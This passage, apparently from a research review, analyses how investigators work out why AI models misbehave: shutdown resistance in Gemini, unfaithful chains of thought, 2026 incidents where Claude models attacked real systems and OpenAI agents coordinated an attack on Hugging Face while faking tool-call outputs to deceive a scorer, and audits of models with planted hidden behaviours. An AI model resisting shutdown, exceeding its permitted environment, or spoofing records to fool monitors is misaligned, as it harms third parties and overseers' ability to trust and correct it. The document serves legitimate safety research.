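Saving its work or submitting its answers early counted as non-compliance, so Gemini's 7 per cent compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. When it failed to comply after a warning at the start, its chain of thought always mentioned needing to finish the task or avoid losing progress. Google DeepMind concluded that the instructions were ambiguous and that the environment provides little evidence of a survival drive. The version with the wiping threat is the most informative, because a model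 that valued its survival should have resisted more there.

The clarified instructions gave the shutdown priority. They also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Part of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent therefore came from telling Gemini how to comply. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

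*Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* reports that Palisade's clarified prompts reduced the resistance without removing it, and Google DeepMind confirmed that they were less effective than its own. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran over 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. Ambiguity may explain Gemini's behaviour in Google DeepMind's environment, but it doesn't fully explain the results for every model and prompt.

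A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's post made a different objection, that a model which resists shutdown in order to finish its task is reasoning in exactly the way that worries people about more capable systems. On this view, an explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. Another commenter replied that finishing an assigned task is a much narrower motive than a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the narrow motive explains all the results. Both accept the same account of what Gemini was doing, so more edits to this environment are unlikely to settle their disagreement about how worrying it is. That depends on what models do in other situations.

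### What the chain of thought leaves out

All these investigations began with the chain of thought, which often omits what influenced the model. Researchers usually measure this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young tested 12 open models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. This gap is a good reason to preserve the reasoning text after an incident.

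The exact rates are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Some models would also have switched answers without the hint, so some of the apparent concealment may be chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

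Macar and colleagues studied how a hint influences a model that doesn't mention it. They chose 40 questions where a hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely and, for each, picked a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first few sentences of that chain of thought, and let it continue. As they included more sentences, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. Models given the hint also wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, 30 per cent less often.

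An investigator would probably not find a single dishonest sentence in such a text, because the hint had slightly biased many ordinary steps. But the bias was still present in the text, so resampling could measure it.

The chain of thought is not always faithful, so *Model Incrimination* uses it only as a source of hypotheses to test by experiment. This handles false statements well, because a false hypothesis will usually fail its test. For example, when Aditya and Gerson made Kimi K2.5 justify its changes to the investor email, it cited investor protection and the law more often than ethics, but removing the ethical content had the largest effect.

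The protocol works less well when no chain of thought mentions the real cause, because the investigator may never think to test it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* acknowledges that investigators will need other sources of hypotheses if chains of thought become less readable. Outsiders already face this problem, since the leading providers often give them only summaries of the chains of thought. NLAs could provide some hypotheses if someone has built one for the model.

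### Whether there is a motive to find

The distinction between misalignment and mistake assumes that a model either knew it was doing wrong or didn't. The post includes an objection, mostly from Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, that models may not be coherent enough for this assumption to hold. A model could represent a belief at one token and not at the next, or one part of the network could drive an action while another represents it as wrong. We would expect such a model to give conflicting answers about whether it had cheated, as Kimi did.

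In reply, the post defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations. Calling Kimi lazy then means predicting that it will take more shortcuts whenever a task needs more work, whatever is happening inside it. A commenter on *Why Did My Model Do That?* goes further and suggests replacing the question of what a model wants with the questions of which pattern of reasoning the environment triggered and how easily a change in the environment would disrupt it.

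Either approach is enough for an engineer who has to prevent the behaviour from recurring, but a regulator can't use either to determine whether the model knew it was acting against the user's wishes. Some models may not even have motives in the post's sense. When Aditya and Gerson varied who had tampered with the maths test and why, another model, DeepSeek v3.2, covered up for different culprits depending on the reason. They had little confidence that they could predict its response to a new combination of culprit and reason.

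## Two investigations of real incidents in 2026

Researchers developed most of the methods above on staged cases. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests, and investigators had to work out why. Anthropic examined its own models and could rerun them, read their activations and search their training data. At OpenAI, outside investigators had over a thousand transcripts but could not run the model behind most of the activity.

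### What the Claude models did

The Anthropic incidents all happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text, called the flag. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an outside company, Irregular, built all four exercises.

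Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. According to a document in the exercise, someone at the fictional target regularly tried to install a package of that name. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

An internal research model lost its target when the test software shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched for the target, broke into an unrelated company's system and later stopped on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. The model then broke into a third party's machine.

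### Searching millions of transcripts

OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. The search, which relied on AI agents, missed a batch of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found this batch only in August, while assembling material for METR. The batch contained the Opus 4.6 incident from January.

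Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe.

Finding four known incidents is a limited check on a search of this size. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. These incidents were also easier to find than a brief intrusion would have been, because each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of work.

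Transcripts can also mislead a model that reviews them. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, a language model that checks transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half. But in the internal research model's case, the monitor flagged the incident only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Anyone searching for incidents at this scale should probably review each transcript both with and without the chain of thought.

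### From false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic explained that the models had believed they were in a simulation, arguably with good reason, because they had been told in the prompt that there was no internet access. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

The same report contained evidence against this explanation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that issued the security certificates, and partly because it took the 2026 date to be made up.

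In September, Anthropic revised its explanation, attributing the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It also acknowledged that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because its only evidence was what they said they believed. The protocol in *Model Incrimination* involves reading the chain of thought and then testing the explanation found there. For the July report, Anthropic had read the chain of thought but had not tested the explanation.

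### Testing what Mythos 5 believed

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was on the real internet. It showed fresh copies of the model the output of each tool call by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be real. In the original run, the chain of thought clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, which Anthropic gives as 1 per cent. It treated the outputs as part of the simulation 72 per cent of the time and ignored the question 27 per cent of the time. (Three of the run's 1,881 actions would be well under 1 per cent, so Anthropic must have counted only some of them.)

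This comparison probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model could ignore it. Anthropic had also told the original model that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. Still, a model weighing the evidence fairly should have become less sure that it was in a simulation as the signs of a real network accumulated.

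Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to its plan, it said they might in about 88 per cent of answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at about action 1,400. It then rose to about 40 per cent after the software condensed the earlier transcript to save space, which suggests that the answers depended heavily on the surrounding text.

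The model's answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers normally and in 27 per cent when told that its answer was a private note. When it acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56 per cent of cases it went back to saying it was certain that the environment was simulated, and in 7 per cent it stopped or scaled back its actions.

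Anthropic concludes that some of these contradictory answers cannot be honest reports of the model's beliefs. But the model might not have had a settled belief to report, as Lindsey's objection in the previous section would suggest. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

The most important test of the July explanation was whether changing the evidence changed the model's actions. Anthropic resampled from action 58, when the model was exploring the network, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. Anthropic edited the preceding output to include signs of a real or a fake internet, such as certificate details.

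At action 67, when the model saw signs of a real internet, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45 per cent. At action 58, it acted outside that environment in 74 to 89 per cent of runs, whatever the evidence. These results suggest that a false belief was not driving the attack, because correcting the belief should have reduced the attacks.

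However, the edits may not have corrected the belief. When Anthropic asked the model at the end of these runs whether its actions might affect real people or systems, adding signs of a real internet increased how often it acknowledged this only from 10 to 17 per cent, and the error bars overlapped. The model may have mentioned that the target could be real without taking the possibility seriously.

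Mythos 5 behaved differently when it had stronger evidence that the host was real. After Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulated service, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. It therefore seems that Mythos 5 would not attack systems that were certainly real, but would attack ones that were probably real. It never systematically tested whether they were real, which Anthropic calls negligent.

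Anthropic also suspected that the model continued partly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the message and the next action.

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

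Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7. The experiment's design may have exaggerated the effect. The turns after the reminder apparently came from the original transcript, which had no reminder, so the model was continuing a record in which it seemed to have already ignored the instruction. The result is still useful to an investigator because it suggests that an instruction's effect can depend heavily on where it appears in the transcript.

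### Doubts in the activations

Anthropic then looked in Mythos 5's activations for signs of doubt about what it was writing. It used the template lens, which scores single words, and NLAs, which produce descriptions.

The template lens detected words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6 per cent of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, and at 8.2 per cent in matched control sentences. None of this hedging appeared in the text the model wrote. The difference is small, and a sentence about whether something is simulated may call up such words because of its subject.

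Anthropic also ran NLAs on the 234 actions in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation. For 44 of them (19 per cent), an NLA description indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic counted only cases where the surrounding text didn't contain the word "real" or question whether the environment was real, so the NLA was not simply repeating the text.

The 19 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the NLAs produce such descriptions in a simulated test. The word "real" can also be ambiguous. One description of a cryptocurrency wallet as real, funded and unauthenticated might only mean that the wallet worked.

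The NLAs also indicated rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model said that its actions were harmless and the environment simulated. An answer counted only if the signal appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five NLA runs. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might just describe the text rather than indicate rationalisation.

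Anthropic added a control for the internal research model. It found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on, and found no reliable signal in answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The strength of this control depends on the number of answers in which the model stopped. At a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 answers would show no signal about half the time.

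Anthropic calls the activation evidence for Mythos 5 weak and inconclusive on its own, because NLAs confabulate and single-word scores are hard to interpret. It says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, since researchers have the most experience with them. This ranking is surprising after the mistake in July. The case for the revised explanation rests largely on comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts. These comparisons are also less sensitive to errors by the language models that graded the results.

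### Different models, different causes

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three it had examined, stopped when it recognised a real company. The September assessment weakened this evidence. When Anthropic resampled from the point where the model had stopped and let it take up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of runs.

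The decision depended on evidence that the company was real, because replacing its name with a fictitious one reduced the rate to zero. Starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real raised the rate to 100 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for a neutral opening. The model could respond properly when its target was real, but it rarely did so unprompted.

A low stopping rate at one point doesn't mean the model would have continued indefinitely. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

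Before it attacked, the research model had been more careful than Mythos 5. It spent about 50,000 tokens examining whether the internet was real, but classed only 31 per cent of the evidence as real, whereas a fresh copy classed 66 per cent as real. It was also willing to give up when told it could. Anthropic added an instruction allowing it to abandon a broken task without penalty, then resampled from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone. The model abandoned the task within four turns every time.

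Opus 4.7 had no illusions about its target. It said that the company was real in 89 per cent of follow-up answers, but in 75 per cent it also said that it had permission to attack. Anthropic tested the two beliefs separately:

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
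| A notice on the site prohibiting access | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining activity after the notice was reading, with no attempts to alter anything or get past a login. Opus 4.7's relevant mistake was about authorisation, and Anthropic criticises the model for hardly ever questioning whether it had permission. An investigator who looked only at the harmful acts might have assumed that all the models needed the same correction.

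Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to test other models. In one scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. These tests can compare models' willingness to act on that conclusion, but they can't show what a model would do on the real internet.

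### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for the cause of the biased reasoning in training but did not find a definitive one. It wrote 12 scenarios that tended to elicit such reasoning, ran each one five times per model and had a model grade the results from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more bias. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most older models scored between 4.5 and 5.9, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored below 2.

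If training had rewarded the behaviour, it should have become more common as training went on. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning, but only 2.0 per cent near the end. In about 0.025 per cent of episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that it was in a simulation. These episodes mostly involved practice computer tasks, some of which had no working solution. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulated settings may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

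Anthropic had a few early training exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, but it dropped them from the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now considers dropping them a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. In a later experiment, it took a version of Mythos 5 from the middle of training and continued training it with a broader set of such exercises. The average bias score fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

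This shows that different training could have reduced the problem, but the bias was present before the two versions diverged. The experiment also used more exercises than Anthropic had originally dropped, so it doesn't measure the effect of dropping the original set. Even with the data and the intermediate models, Anthropic found it easier to identify a remedy than a cause.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

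The OpenAI incident involved many more agents. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a flag. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a software-download service called Artifactory and found they could leave messages there by creating folders with chosen names. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

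Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was a contractor for the investigation. The three questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI.

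The investigators could not query the internal research model that powered about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not resample the model to test why the agents had acted as they did. The other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators could use.

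### Checking whether the records were complete

OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also provided a copy of the message board. To check whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues picked messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of only 3 of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, so most of the relevant agents seemed to be missing. OpenAI's larger check put the coverage at roughly 30 per cent.

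OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of them. In a new sample of 100 messages, Wijk and colleagues found the exact action that produced 93 and probably identified the agent that wrote six more. If the transcripts had covered the writers of only 95 per cent of messages, a result this good would occur about 4 per cent of the time. This is a better check than finding known incidents again, because the sample included messages that nobody had singled out before.

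The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators worked them out from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They estimated the times in between by assuming that steps were evenly spaced. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Most of the known times were close together, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are in the stretches without clocks.

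The investigators knew the time and author of most messages, so they could follow projects across many agents. In one project, agents wanted to know how the test would score them, but each agent shut down before scoring began. Some left "trip-wire" scripts that would report on the scorer after they shut down. The reports could help only other agents, and a faulty script could ruin the score of the agent that left it. For this risky task, coordinators recruited agents that were running out of budget. The agents' chains of thought expressed a wish to help peers, and the risks they took make that motive more credible than the statements alone would.

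### Transcripts altered by the agents

The agents also tampered with the evidence. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flag in the approved way, so they developed ways to fake tool calls. An agent could set up a background process to intercept a command and return a false result. In one test, the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST" for a command that should have printed "REAL".

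At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain faked calls. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. The investigators couldn't rule out more ambitious fakes, which would be harder to detect, and their automated search had missed some known tampering. A hash made at collection would not expose these fakes, because it only reveals changes made to a record afterwards.

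The message board was a partly independent record, but it was not fully secure either. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and reported that agents had obtained administrator access to the system running Artifactory by 19 July. Wijk and colleagues thought agents were unlikely to have materially altered the messages.

### How sure the investigators were

Most of the transcripts were too long to read, often millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious code change with an innocent-looking label but didn't make clear that it was deceptive. Anthropic's monitor similarly accepted Mythos 5's claims about the simulation.

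GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They describe their answers as preliminary and say they are less sure of their understanding than they would be for an incident simple enough to examine by hand.

This uncertainty matters most for rare behaviour and for findings that something did not happen. The searches found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans, and none in which an agent tried to. They also found little reasoning about hiding from people, although agents often discussed evading automated security checks. The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions is stronger, because many said so explicitly. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

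### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI published its own report at the same time, and neither was a check on the other. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their remit did not include confirming its claims.

The accounts emphasise different motives. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of agents trying to solve their tasks, and says the agents thought Hugging Face might host relevant solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Their analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or runs for about 30 per cent, but nobody checked these classifications in detail.

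A better argument for their view is that the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. A stolen answer would have added little, whereas information about the scorer could have helped them submit the flag without being disqualified. OpenAI had not switched on the check the agents feared, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. The motives overlap, since an agent could study another agent's run for its solution or for clues about scoring.

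OpenAI's account also begins earlier, with agents leaving each other notes in Artifactory during training in May. According to OpenAI, the internal research model trained while this unintended message board and internet access were available. The model may therefore have learned to look for other agents there, but Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this because training was out of scope. The reports also differ on smaller details. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI reports 14. Both numbers could be right if only some of the credentials were tested at first.

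### The questions METR wanted to ask

On 28 July, METR published a list of questions for investigations of this kind. Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI investigation closely resemble questions on that list:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were their key actions, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
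- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they collaborate?

OpenAI added a seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigation left out three topics from METR's list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and how it could be corrected. Anthropic examined versions of all three in its own investigation, using its wider transcript search, simulations and training records.

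| | Anthropic's investigation of its own models | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Up to 481 million scanned, three incidents studied in depth | About 1,300, supplied by OpenAI |
| Rerunning the models | Yes | Not the main model |
| Activations | Yes | Not among the evidence |
| Training records | Yes | Out of scope |
| Check for missing records | Found known incidents again | Traced random messages to their authors |
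| Control over publication | Anthropic | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

The OpenAI investigation could establish what the agents did and what they wrote about it, but had few ways to test why they did it. Anthropic could run those tests, but it was judging its own models and chose what to publish. Its willingness to revise its July explanation is some evidence of good faith, and it published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of the most serious case.

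Redactions limited how much readers could check in the OpenAI case. The investigators' private report contained over 100 verbatim extracts from chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

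METR also has an agreement to investigate the Claude incidents, which could combine independence with much better access. Anthropic says that METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The work was to last eight weeks at first, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues dealt with Anthropic's risk report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a different subject. METR could publish its main conclusions from that assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If Anthropic made similar redactions to a report on the incidents, readers would have an independent verdict on the models' motives but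 could do little to check it.

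## Tests on models with a hidden behaviour planted in them

Nobody knows the true causes of the 2026 incidents, so nobody can check the explanations against them. To measure how often a method gets the right answer, researchers train a model to behave in some odd or harmful way, and usually also train it not to admit this. They then give the model to investigators who have limited tools and don't know what behaviour was planted, and score their answers.

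### The auditing game of 2025

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks and colleagues in 2025, set the pattern for these tests. Its target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Invented documents about a supposed Oxford study had taught the target 52 false beliefs about the biases of reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers in training. The model on which Kocher and colleagues tried Diff Mining held the same beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an investigator has to find the motive that connects the odd behaviours, not just notice one of them, such as putting chocolate in every recipe.

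Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams that played found the motive. Four teams are too few to measure how much a particular tool helps, and people can't play again once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time and tended to stick to its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Both rates may be too high, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents.

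Interpretability tools helped these agents to win, but mainly by leading them to the training data that revealed the planted behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into written descriptions, could help an agent that had no access to that data. They trained the NLA only on generic text. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then found this described in the NLA's output as a known reward-model bias. Anthropic reports that the agent won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with NLAs and under 3 per cent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

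The improvement is large, but at least 85 per cent of the investigations still failed. The NLA also started as a copy of the target, so it had indirectly acquired some information from the invented documents. Its success depended on the layer it read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose one just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located the idea of reward-model bias. An NLA for a later layer named individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

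NLAs added nothing when agents could search only the body of text containing the invented documents, because a search for "reward model" found them almost at once. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they mostly searched data from the later stages of training, where they expected to find the fault.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on a single model can't show whether it works in general. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, contains 56 models, made by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging the models from confessing. All the models began as Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. One favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third becomes steadily more peppy as a conversation goes on.

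Half of the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 conversations, half of which showed it. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers had another model rewrite these confessions to remove the admission. The milder concealment training taught the models to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger version, KTO, also penalised the original confessions.

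The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In all 13 set-ups it can chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of them it also has an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every target in every set-up, so each set-up's overall score comes from 896 runs.

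Three of the extra tools are prompting techniques. The agent can write the start of the target's answer, make the target write the user's next message, or have it continue text outside the chat format. Each technique also has an assisted version, in which another model writes many varied prompts and the agent receives all the results.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
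| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of the three tricks, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Starting the target's answer, assisted | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's next message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Continuing text, assisted | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Target's activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

How a behaviour was trained into a model affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2 per cent on conversation-trained models with KTO. Having the model continue a text worked in over 80 per cent of runs on the document-trained models, probably because the models reproduced the kind of document they had learned from.

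Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. They barely changed the rate on conversation-trained models with the milder concealment training, and lowered it by three to four points on both KTO groups. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An investigator who doesn't know how a model was trained can't tell which of these results applies to it.

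### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Some tools produced good evidence without improving the agent's score. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It arose partly because agents neglected their tools. In two-thirds of the runs where an agent could have the target continue text, the agent never did. When agents could write the start of the target's answer, they often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

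Other tools distracted the agent. With Petri's summaries, it found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But its success in finding an animal-welfare behaviour fell from 60 runs to 37. Agents that read the summaries asked the target about a third as many questions. Steering the activations towards honesty made targets report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

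The agent also misread evidence. One target wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that researchers can label, showed features for the format of programming-contest problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for the cheating. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

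A low score therefore doesn't prove that a tool is uninformative. A more capable investigator might do better with the same output.

### Adding innocent models

AuditBench doesn't measure false accusations. All 56 targets have a planted behaviour, the agent knows that there is one to find, and it is not penalised for nine wrong guesses. A real investigator has to consider that the model may have no hidden behaviour.

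In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to judge the five models. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for the others. The agent's own reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, because the clearest examples were lost among thousands of conversations showing milder faults. The auditor found the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

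Two benign models are too few to give a useful false-positive rate, and the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide. The result still matters for incident work because it shows how averaging over many transcripts can obscure a few incriminating ones.

### Training a model to describe itself

Investigators can also alter a copy of the suspect so that it reveals more than the original would. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, do this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they attach to a model:

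1. Train about 600 versions of one base model, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks.
2. Train a single adapter so that, when it is attached to any of these versions, the model describes its own behaviour.
3. Try the adapter on versions held back from step 2, and train it further to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.
4. Attach it to a suspect model derived from the same base, and ask about unusual habits.

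With the adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best earlier tool that uses a model's internals. But they seem to have left out assisted text continuation, which scored 58.0 per cent in Sheshadri and colleagues' results, so the adapter's lead over prompting may be only one percentage point. On the target from the auditing game, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it, but never the motive behind them.

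The adapter's own answers included a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. It is hard to know how impressive this is because the adapter has a high false-positive rate, as Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge. They say it tends to attribute behaviours from its own training to models that lack them. They had no versions of the 70-billion-weight model without a planted behaviour to use as controls, so the false-positive rate on such models is unknown.

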